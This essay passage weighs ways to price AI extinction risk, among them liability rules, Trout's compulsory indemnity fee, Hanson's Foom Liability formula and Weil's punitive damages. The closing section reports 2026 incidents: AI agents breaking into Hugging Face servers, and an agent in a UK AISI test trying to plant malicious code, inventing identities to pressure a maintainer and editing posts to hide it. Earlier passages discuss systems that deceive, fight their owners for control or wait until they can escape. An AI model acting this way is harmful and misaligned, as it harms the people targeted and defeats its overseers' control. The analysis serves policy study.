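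A workable scheme needs a liability rule, under which everyone receives a set payment and those who would have refused must bear the risk anyway. Soares moves towards such a rule when he discusses premiums that might not match his own view of the danger. But the people who would have refused have not agreed to a trade, so by his own standard the developer has still taken something from them.

Courts already put a price on harm when they award damages. Fennell (2007) points out in *Property and Half-Torts* that tort scholars treat a risky activity separately from the harm that may follow. Soares's scheme needs a price for the risk alone, before any harm has occurred.

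It also needs someone with power over people who never agreed to the price. Private arbitrators would struggle to claim that power. Nozick argues that a private protection agency has only the rights its members transfer to it. No member has a right to consent for a stranger, so seven billion people who liked the price could not accept it for the remaining billion. Nozick sometimes allows people to cross a boundary without consent when negotiating would cost too much, as it surely would with eight billion people, but not when the act is as frightening as this one. A libertarian who accepts a small state could let it set the price, but a follower of Rothbard could not, and Warren argues that Nozick's own case for even a minimal state fails at every step.

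### Why some people would refuse any price

Some people would refuse for reasons other than stubbornness or greed. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 80, death at 0, and the best life that money could buy at 100. If she accepts a 20% risk of death in return for unlimited money, she has an 80% chance of a life worth 100, which averages 80, the same as her present life. No payment could compensate her for a risk above 20%.

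Her price also climbs steeply before that point. Suppose a payment of *c* adds 20*c*/(*c* + $2.5 million) points to her life, so the first $2.5 million takes her from 80 to 90 and each further dollar adds less. She will accept a risk *p* if (1 − *p*) times her improved rating is at least 80. The smallest payment she will accept is therefore $10 million × *p*/(1 − 5*p*).

| Risk of death | Payment at a flat $10 million per life | Payment she would accept |
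|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| 19% | $1.9 million | $38 million |
| 20% or more | $2 million or more | No amount |

The price rises without limit because money is no use to her if she dies, and each extra dollar adds less to her life if she survives. The ratings are invented, but anyone who gets less and less out of money will have some level of risk above which no payment is enough. That level may be lower for someone who is already very comfortable. If she rated her present life at 95, no payment could persuade her to take a risk above 5%. People also sometimes accept dangerous work to leave money to their children, and extinction removes that reason.

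Most people might well accept a 1% risk for some sum of money, and the people who vetoed it would mainly be an unusual few. If the risk were 20%, a liability rule would force it on many people whom no sum could compensate.

### The power to bill for harm that has not happened

Rothbard's warning about vitamins applies to an authority that sets these prices. An official who disliked a company could claim that its product had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world and, at $10 million per life, bill it $80 million. The company could not refute the claim by pointing to a spotless record, because almost every activity with such a small risk would have one.

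The best reply is to limit the power instead of giving it up. A court can stop the man with the revolver before he fires, and few people think that allowing this leads to compulsory vitamins. The law could ignore extinction risks below, say, one in 10,000, and require the authority to prove its estimate to an independent court. That would protect nearly every ordinary business. Rothbard would allow force only against an attack or an overt and immediate threat. His rule completely prevents abuse of the power, but it also means that nobody could use force to stop a developer from taking a 1% chance of killing everyone.

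Whoever chose the risk estimate would still have power over AI developers. Estimates range from 0.38% to 20% and beyond, and a court would have no record of past disasters to help it choose. But even the lowest estimate produces a bill of $304 trillion, so choosing any figure in that range would in practice ban the project. A libertarian who distrusts officials has good reason to want any such ban declared openly rather than presented as a price.

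### Losing everything without being robbed

Soares's argument covers AI that kills people, but people could also lose almost everything to AI without anyone attacking them. AI systems might gradually become better than humans at every job, then outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford to live.

In libertarian terms, an AI developer whose systems outbid people may violate nobody's rights. Rothbard allowed force against an invasion of property but not against a loss of income. People who organise a boycott are within their rights, even if their reason is bad and a shopkeeper loses much of his trade. Block gives the example of a man who buys a loaf of bread and raises the price slightly, so that someone else can no longer afford one. The buyer has committed no crime, and by the same reasoning the developer would owe nothing to the people its systems outbid.

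Libertarians can reply that people who lose their jobs still own their property. Someone with land or shares could live on the income, which might rise a lot as AI made the economy richer. If AI systems tricked people out of what they owned, that would be fraud, which Rothbard treated as a form of theft. This answer is reasonable for people with property, but it does not help someone whose only asset is the ability to work.

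Nozick offers that person a little more protection. He imagines someone who buys up all the land around a neighbour and leaves him no way out except by trespassing. Every purchase is voluntary, but Nozick rejects the result by appealing to a limit on what people may acquire through exchange. A similar limit might stop AI systems and their owners from buying up everything that other people need to live, but it would not entitle those people to a payment before the systems were built.

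## How the price of an extinction risk could be set

To bill a developer before a disaster, someone has to estimate the value of what the disaster would destroy and the probability that it will happen. The value of a statistical life can be used to make a rough estimate of the loss. The probability is harder to estimate because there are no past human extinctions to count, and the usual ways of paying people to reveal what they believe depend on checking their answers later, which no one could do after an extinction.

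### Markets and bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. If traders give a candidate a 30% chance of winning an election, a contract that pays $1 if she wins should cost about 30 cents. But a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2030 would cost almost nothing, however likely traders thought the disaster was, because none of them would be alive to collect.

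The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way around this in *Refuge Markets*. People would trade tickets to a refuge built to survive a catastrophe, and the tickets would cost more when a catastrophe looked likely. This might work for a pandemic, but ticket prices would be a poor measure of the risk from an AI system that could reach the people in the refuge, because a ticket would then be as worthless as the contract.

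Another way to set the price is through a bet that pays the pessimist first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, describes paying Greg Colburn $250. Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky accepted the same kind of bet from Caplan in 2017.

The bet is in effect a loan at about 19% a year above inflation, and how much can be inferred from it about Colburn's beliefs depends on how else he could have raised the money. Suppose a bank would lend him $250 for four years, roughly the length of the bet, at 2% a year above inflation. He would have to repay about $271 instead of $500. No lender can collect after an extinction, so the bank loan would be the better deal however likely he thought doom was. If he had no other way to get the money, and valued a dollar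 today no more than a dollar in 2030, he should take the bet only if he put the chance of doom above 50%. But someone who urgently needed cash might take it while expecting the world to survive. The 2017 bet is even weaker evidence about beliefs. Doubling the money over 13 years is a rate of only 5.5%, so someone who had to pay 6% elsewhere would have gained from the bet even if he was sure the world would survive.

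A commenter at Econlib (2017) pointed out that Caplan's bet also depended on both parties, or their estates, remembering to settle in 2030, and thought this mattered most. Caplan could ask for collateral, but a pessimist who has to lock up his money loses the benefit of being paid early.

This noise hides small risks. A 0.38% chance of extinction should add about $1 to the fair repayment on a four-year, $250 loan, about the same as a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the interest rate. People's wider financial choices are just as hard to interpret. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that people have little reason to save whether they expect extinction or a utopia in which savings don't matter.

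### Trout's compulsory indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would ask experts instead. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, developers must pay the government a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. In return, the government covers the developer's liability if the model causes a disaster. Size is measured in "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the methods. Trout wants developers alone to be strictly liable for these disasters, because they can reduce the risk most cheaply. In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, he leaves smaller losses to compulsory private insurance.

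The fee combines two estimates. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, decides how bad each type of disaster would be. Respondents to a regular survey, perhaps yearly, estimate how likely a model of a given size is to cause each disaster within a given time. Most respondents would be independent experts, but the developers must answer too, because they know things about their systems that nobody else does. They can report how dangerous a system is without revealing how it works. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a large new model until it has answered the next one.

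Trout accepts that governments too are judgment-proof against extinction risk, meaning they could not pay for the damage. A government could therefore offer nothing in return for the fee. He says the scheme could also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a tax set equal to the harm an activity does to other people.

A plain tax would differ from Trout's scheme mainly in disasters that people survive. Without an indemnity, the developer worth $100 billion could still lose everything it had. Trout justifies the indemnity by arguing that governments cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an important industry, so they may as well charge for that help beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a government can ask for something in return if it commits itself in advance.

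Either kind of charge makes a developer more careful only if being careful lowers it. Trout criticises the US government's fees for nuclear operators, which were a fixed multiple of each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce its fee only by designing a smaller plant. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on effective compute, and it would have the same fault if it were based on nothing else. A precaution that halves the risk will halve the fee only if the survey covers models with and without that precaution and somebody checks that the developer took it. Trout mentions individualised fees, so he presumably has something like this in mind.

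Trout proposes spending at least part of the revenue on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the fund tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives a project $4 million, the fund adds nothing. If four companies give $1 million each, the fund adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but a company can exploit it by posing as several contributors, and Trout says the scheme would need defences against that. None of this money goes to the people at risk, so the scheme wouldn't satisfy Soares, though it might deter developers.

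### Paying experts for honest answers

Since nobody can check an expert's answer about extinction, Trout relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised for questions with no checkable answer. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each one. The score for an answer is

log (actual share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share),

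where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted score above zero, and answers that turn out less common score below zero. Hanson considers it a big advantage over prediction markets, as he writes in *Surprising Popularity*, that the people running the survey never need to learn the truth.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of a survey that asks whether people have exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. They therefore expect the group to underestimate how common it is, which makes "yes" their best answer.

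For AI, suppose the survey asks whether a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Before forming their own views, all the experts think it equally likely that 60% of them will end up believing "yes" or that only 20% will. An expert who comes to believe "yes" now thinks the 60% case has a 75% chance, so she predicts that half of the group will say "yes". An expert who believes "no" gives the 60% case one chance in three and predicts that a third will say "yes". If everyone answers honestly and 60% say "yes", the average prediction was 42.5%, so "yes" scores log (60 ÷ 42.5), or 0.34. The other scores follow in the same way, using natural logarithms:

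| Answer | Score if 60% say "yes" | Score if 20% say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "No" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

The expert who believes "yes" expects to score 0.11 if she answers honestly and −0.19 if she lies, while the expert who believes "no" expects 0.05 and −0.28. The full method also scores the predictions, so that people make them carefully too.

The result holds only if each expert believes the others are honest, and the theory also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and updates them correctly. Weaver and Prelec doubted that real people meet these conditions, so they tested the method. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, 24 of them fake, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants competed for $25 prizes based on their truth-serum scores, while others had the same chance of winning $25 by lottery. Those who competed on score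 claimed to recognise fewer fakes, even when the researchers also offered them 10 cents for each item they said they recognised.

That is encouraging, but a participant who claimed all 24 fakes gained only $2.40 by lying. Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods of this kind and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Trout agrees that the method needs more tests.

Honest experts can also share the same error, and the truth serum doesn't correct for that. It works less well when everyone has just seen the same poll, because their predictions no longer reflect what they privately know. Trout would bar participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, but polls about extinction are public and widely quoted. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a standard survey question,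 and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people had written, including published polls. An expert short of time might also repeat what others have written, or ask one of the models.

### How developers could game the survey

A developer whose fee depends on the survey has a reason to say the risk is low. Trout's first remedy is to make the truth-serum payments so large that lying costs more than it saves. In the example, an expert who believes "yes" loses about 0.3 points by saying "no". If the lie would save her company $50 million in fees, each point would have to be worth about $165 million. At that rate, an academic who scored −0.59 would owe nearly $100 million, so the government would have to limit such stakes to developers or pay the winners without charging the losers.

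Trout's other remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Developers could still all save money by agreeing to report low risks, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and making its rivals pay more. Trout would add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. But a company that gains when its rivals pay more has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the truth-serum payments would have to outweigh that temptation too.

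Developers could also try to influence the independent experts, many of whom may hope for a grant or a job from them. Or they could avoid the fee by stopping a training run just below the threshold or moving it to a country that doesn't charge.

### The precedent of dangerous virus research

Researchers at Oxford had proposed a similar charge for biology. In 2012, several groups published experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said this "gain-of-function" research would help prevent pandemics, and critics feared it would start one. The US government paused funding and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only in words.

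Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, argued that funders need only an estimate of the risk. Someone would add the expected damage to the project's cost, and the scientists who award grants would decide as usual whether the project was worth it. If an experiment had a one in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be one death. At $10 million per death, the grant would have to cover an extra $10 million. A safer experiment that could answer the same question would then look much cheaper.

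Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offered two ways to set the price. Governments could require laboratories to buy insurance against strict liability, or a state body could estimate the risk and charge them for it. Insurers would have a financial reason to get the price right, whereas a state body might give in to political pressure. But a state charge would work even if nobody could trace an outbreak to a particular laboratory, and it would not require an insurer willing to cover a pandemic that might kill hundreds of millions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not choose between the two. The political scientist Roger Pielke later favoured insurance in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, and would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers would cover it.

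For extinction, only the state charge makes sense, and Trout's scheme is a version of it with a survey in place of the state's own assessors. The biologists' problem was easier, though, because an assessor can use records of laboratory accidents to estimate the chance that a virus escapes, and models of epidemics to estimate how far it would spread. Those figures are uncertain, but they are based on past events, while estimates of extinction from AI rest much more on judgement.

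The published version of the proposal, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), warns against raising a laboratory's charge when it reports an accident or a near miss, because laboratories would then stop reporting them. The same would apply to AI developers. This makes the risk harder to price, since near misses are some of the best evidence of how dangerous a developer is.

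### How far the estimates differ

The research group AI Impacts published the newest large survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied. Kauk reports that in the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

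If every expert's estimate gets equal weight, a fee meant to equal the expected harm should be based on the mean estimate, which makes it nearly twice as high as a fee based on the median.

Forecasters who spend more time on these questions disagree just as much. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. In the institute's earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on 38 questions with answers known by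 mid-2025, so past accuracy does not settle who is right. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who finds 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate but says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

These figures can be turned into a fee by assuming that 1,000 large training runs will share the whole risk equally. The table treats each estimate as a chance of extinction, which overstates that chance when the estimate also includes disasters with survivors.

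| Estimate | Who gives it | Fee per run at $10 million per life | Fee per run at $1 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptical forecasters | $96 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 2% | Expert panel, slow progress | $1.6 trillion | $160 billion |
| 10% | Expert panel, rapid progress; median AI researcher | $8 trillion | $800 billion |
| 20% | Worried experts | $16 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

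The fee ranges from $9.6 billion under the lowest estimate to $1.6 trillion under the highest, which is 167 times as much. The largest technology companies could probably pay the lower fee for an important model, but no company could pay the higher one.

Estimates for smaller disasters don't give a clear price either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the five years to 2030. The experts' average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities if developers and governments carried on as usual. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. A 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion. If each death is valued at $10 million, the same chance of a million deaths is an expected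 loss of $2.15 trillion. The agency that sets these values would therefore have as much influence over the fee as the experts who estimate the probabilities.

### Whether a bad price is better than none

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an explicit estimate, even a very uncertain one, is better than an implicit one because it shows people what they disagree about. Charging nothing is an implicit estimate that the risk is zero.

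The strongest case for a rough fee is its effect on precautions. Suppose a developer can halve the risk of one training run for $1 billion. At $10 million per life, this would save it $48 billion in fees on the sceptics' estimate and $8 trillion on the worried experts' estimate. Even on the sceptics' estimate at $1 million per life, it would save $4.8 billion. The developer takes the precaution in all three cases, despite the wide gap between the estimates. The two groups only need to agree that the precaution roughly halves the risk, which may be easier than agreeing on how large the risk is.

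An error does more damage when the developer is deciding whether to train the model at all, because too high a fee would stop projects worth having. In the simplest economic model, where the number of projects falls steadily as the fee rises, the loss from a wrong fee grows with the square of the error. Any fee below twice the true expected harm is therefore better than no fee. A fee based on a 0.12% risk improves on no fee if the true risk is above 0.06%, but one based on a 20% risk does so only if the true risk is above 10%. This is a reason to start with a low estimate, though if the worried experts are right, a low fee might correct only a small part of the problem.

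A low fee could also do harm if people mistook it for the real price of the risk. A developer that had paid might claim it owed the public nothing more, and officials might feel less need to inspect it. So a government that starts with a low fee should keep its power to forbid a training run and say openly that it chose the low figure because experts disagree, not because it believes the risk is that small.

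## Suing over accidents that could have been far worse

A fee like Trout's depends on someone estimating how dangerous a system is before it has hurt anybody. A court could instead wait until the system does some smaller harm, then make its developer pay for both that harm and the catastrophe the system risked causing. Criminal law already works a little like this. As Weil pointed out on AXRP, an attacker who tries to kill someone gets a longer sentence than one who only means to beat him up, even if the victim survives.

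### Hanson's formula

Hanson, the economist who suggested refuge markets, proposed such a rule in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system trying to improve itself makes a huge, secret breakthrough and quickly becomes far more capable. Its values also change, but its owners notice nothing wrong until it can resist them or hide its plans, and then it kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do. He wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger was high and cost little if it was low.

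Many separate things have to go wrong in this scenario. Hanson expects accidents involving only some of these failures to be much more common than accidents involving all of them. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control but lack the range of abilities needed to do existential damage. If owners must pay more the closer an accident comes to the full scenario, their efforts to avoid smaller accidents should also make the worst one less likely.

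Hanson would make owners strictly liable, because nobody knows what proper care would be, and would require them to carry insurance. He sets the damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm the victims suffered, and *M* (above zero) and *F* (above one) are numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
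- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owner

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2, and an accident with four of these signs does $10 million of harm. The owner owes $11 million × 2⁴, or $176 million. The choice of *F* matters enormously when there are many signs:

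| Signs present | Damages if *F* = 2 | Damages if *F* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | $11 million |
| Four | $176 million | $891 million |
| Eight | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

*M* matters when an alarming accident does almost no harm. With *F* at 2, an accident that cost its victims $1,000 but showed all eight signs would still cost the owner $256 million.

Multiplying damages by the same number *F* for every sign makes sense if each sign makes a catastrophe *F* times more likely. Hanson offers no evidence that it does, and Weil told AXRP that the formula struck him as fairly arbitrary. Many of the signs are also matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counted. With *F* at 2, counting it would double the damages. The attraction of *Foom Liability* is that people who accept the formula need only argue about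 *M* and *F*. Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is far greater than Hanson does, said he could see the rule helping if the whole world enforced it.

### Weil's version

Weil would try to charge developers for the risk directly. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes combining strict liability with compulsory insurance and punitive damages. The amount of insurance required would depend on a system's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could release the system only if an insurer would sell it that much cover. Weil expects this to restrain developers who think the danger is imaginary, because insurers are more cautious. Punitive damages would address the risk of harm too large to insure. For example, a developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of cover would face punitive damages only for the risk of harm above that amount.

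Weil's reasoning extends an older argument by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky. If only one victim in ten sues, a wrongdoer who pays only that victim's actual loss leaves 90% of the harm uncompensated. Making the wrongdoer pay that victim ten times the loss corrects this. Weil applies the same logic to people who could not sue because a catastrophe had killed them or destroyed the courts.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The system was misaligned, meaning it pursued its goal in ways its developer did not intend. The developer was lucky that the misalignment came to light in a drug trial, and could not have been sure beforehand that the system would do nothing worse.

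On AXRP, Weil gave illustrative odds for a case like this. Suppose releasing the system had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million per life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second, as before, to $80 billion, so the developer should expect to pay $81 billion in punitive damages.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for dividing this sum among the people who sue. In slightly different letters, each claimant's share is

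*S* = *U* × (*c* ÷ *C*) × (*e* ÷ *E*).

Here *U* is the total expected uninsurable harm, $81 billion in the example. The claimant's compensatory damages are *c*, and *C* is the total that the developer should have expected to pay all claimants. The variable *e* measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm to this claimant would also halve the uninsurable risk, *e* is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average of *e* across all the injuries.

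Suppose the developer should have expected ten lawsuits, each for $5 million of harm. If all ten injuries are equally related to the catastrophe, each case carries $8.1 billion in punitive damages. But suppose the system harmed five of the patients by deceiving them (*e* = 1) and the other five by misreading a dosage chart (*e* = 0.2). The average *e* is 0.6, so each deceived patient's case carries $13.5 billion and each of the others carries $2.7 billion. The total is still $81 billion.

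A patient who could collect $13.5 billion for a $5 million injury would have an incentive to get injured. Weil suggests giving some of the punitive damages to someone other than the claimant, and Hanson would spread most of the extra money much more widely.

### When the award is more than the company has

A developer worth $100 billion could pay ten awards of $8.1 billion, but thirteen would total $105 billion and bankrupt it. The shortfall would be much larger if near misses were rare. Suppose the developer expected only a one-in-ten chance of a single lawsuit. The award would have to be $810 billion to make it pay $81 billion on average. The developer could pay only $100 billion, so its expected payment would be $10 billion.

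The scheme therefore depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he thinks punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

For extinction, even 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would be far too few. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion, which is 800,000 times what the $100 billion developer owns. The developer could pay each award only if near misses were at least 800,000 times as common as extinction. Weil's odds meet this condition in the example above only because they imply ten lawsuits for every one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a ratio of ten million to one. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the scheme would cover losses of up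 to $100 trillion, or ten million deaths.

The developer also cannot pay more than $100 billion, however many people sue. That limits the extinction risk it could pay for to about 1.25 in a million per system, the same limit as under Soares's scheme.

An award that the company cannot fully pay may still change what it does. The developer in the first example had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion loss and would not spend $1 billion to halve that chance, because doing so saved it only $0.5 billion. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, so the developer also has a 10% chance of a near miss. The punitive damages would be $500 billion, so a near miss would bankrupt it too. If the precaution halves both chances, it saves the developer $5.5 billion, so the developer buys it. A modest number of near misses is therefore enough to correct its decision about the precaution, but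 the developer is still too willing to build the system, since its remaining expected loss is $5.5 billion and society's is $25 billion.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either be safe or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. The system in the clinical trial revealed that it was unsafe because it pursued only one small goal. A system that understood its situation better might behave perfectly until it had a chance to escape human control.

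Weil replied that some dangerous systems would probably act before they were capable enough to succeed. A system might scam people online to build up resources, and even take over the server it ran on, before someone shut it down. Waiting is also risky for such a system, because its developers might retrain it and change its goals. He added that the scheme can work without thousands of accidents, or even a single lawsuit, if developers take enough care because they expect that a dangerous system would probably lead to a lawsuit before it caused a catastrophe.

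Hanson's list gives a rough idea of how common near misses might be. Suppose each of the eight signs appeared in half of all accidents, independently of the others. For every accident with all eight signs, there would be eight with exactly seven, and 255 with fewer than eight. These ratios are encouraging but far below 800,000. The signs are also unlikely to be independent, since a system that fights its owner for control probably deceives people too. The more often the signs occur together, the fewer accidents will show only some of them.

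The systems most able to kill everyone may also be the least likely to cause a near miss first. If so, expected damages will be lowest for the most dangerous systems. Weil says he does not know how often different kinds of harm would come with near misses. If there are good reasons to expect few of them, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

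### Removing the warnings instead of the danger

A developer could also respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the large danger in place. Weil's formula partly prevents this. Suppose the developer in his example fixes some minor flaws and cuts the expected number of lawsuits from ten to five, but does nothing about the $81 billion of uninsurable harm. Each award then doubles to $16.2 billion, and the developer still expects to pay $81 billion.

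This protection fails when lawsuits become so rare that the developer cannot pay the award. If a developer goes from expecting ten lawsuits to having a one-in-ten chance of facing one, its expected payment falls from $81 billion to $10 billion. It saves $71 billion without making extinction any less likely. A developer that eliminated every injury anyone could sue over would pay nothing. Weil told AXRP that he worried about this failure.

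Hiding an accident may be cheaper than preventing it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without working out which model was behind them. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI said its models had carried it out during a test. A developer that expected to pay $8 billion for such an admission would be tempted to say nothing. Farquhar and colleagues had the same worry about laboratories that report accidents. Courts could multiply the damages for developers that hide accidents, but only if someone discovers what they hid.

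### What the jury would have to estimate

Juries already put a figure on pain and suffering, so they could probably value the claimant's own losses. The uninsurable risk is much harder to estimate. Under Weil's formula, it is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, given what the developer knew or should have known.

The accident can lead a jury to overestimate or underestimate the original danger. It suggests that the system was misaligned, which makes the danger look larger. But the developer will probably now withdraw the system, so the chance that it will cause a catastrophe is small. Weil would have experts use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to study, but ignore it when estimating how likely each one was. Testers would estimate the chance that the system was capable of following a route, and the chance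 that it would do so if it could. If a system had a 1% chance of being able to release a lethal virus, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing it if able, that route would add one in a million to the total chance of catastrophe. The sum over all the routes is a lower bound, because nobody will have thought of every route.

The jury would also need a value for the lives at stake, and American law on fatal accidents is a poor guide. Relatives can sue for what they lose when someone dies, and the dead person's estate can sue for what he suffered beforehand. But Weil told AXRP that in almost every state, nobody can sue for what the person's life was worth to him. A quick and painless extinction would leave no bereaved relatives and cause no suffering, so the damages would be zero if a court applied these rules literally. Weil doubts that a court would do so if it accepted the rest of his argument,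 but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

He is not very worried about inaccurate juries. Expert witnesses would disagree with each other, but he argues that developers would still expect to pay roughly the right amount as long as juries were not biased in one direction. A company that might go bankrupt would expect to pay less, however, because it could not pay the largest awards in full, and the more juries disagree, the larger those awards are. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects one lawsuit, in which the correct award is $81 billion. Half of all juries would award $8.1 billion and the other half $153.9 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can pay only $100 billion of the larger one, so it expects to pay about $54 billion.

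As a compromise, Filan suggested that experts spend a year designing a simpler formula that would come close to Weil's results and leave juries little discretion. Weil thought this would be very valuable if anyone could do it. Judges probably would not force juries to follow such a formula, but a legislature could write one into law.

### What American law allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil's scheme is supposed to cover developers that took every known precaution, but they would be neither malicious nor reckless, even if their systems did a great deal of harm.

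The Constitution also limits the size of the award. In the case about Curtis Campbell's crash in Utah, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. It allowed exceptions, such as for a particularly outrageous act that causes only a small financial loss. In Weil's example, the $8.1 billion award is 1,620 times the $5 million injury. At nine times the injury, the ten lawsuits would bring in $450 million in total, less than 0.6% of the $81 billion. Hanson's $176 million is also too high by this standard, since it is the victims' $10 million plus an extra amount more than 16 times as large.

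Weil told AXRP that courts probably would not change these rules on their own. He hopes a state legislature will drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also warn developers of what they might owe, which could meet the Supreme Court's concern that defendants should have fair notice of a punishment. That may not be enough, because the Court also said in Campbell's case that courts may not use punitive damages to rule on other people's hypothetical claims, and nearly all of the $81 billion represents such claims by people who would have died. A legislature might do better to make the charge a penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

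The politics are also difficult. Weil concedes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue, and he has found that many state lawmakers are afraid to oppose the technology companies. He is more hopeful about a future time when the public demands strong action on AI, because making developers pay for the risks they impose will look moderate if lawmakers are already discussing a ban.

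### The incidents of 2026

Several accidents in the summer of 2026 sound like Weil's near misses. The best documented happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. They deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. On 28 July, a security monitor detected data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

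In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

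Later experiments make it harder to dismiss this as a misunderstanding. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it agreed that attacking would be harmful. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

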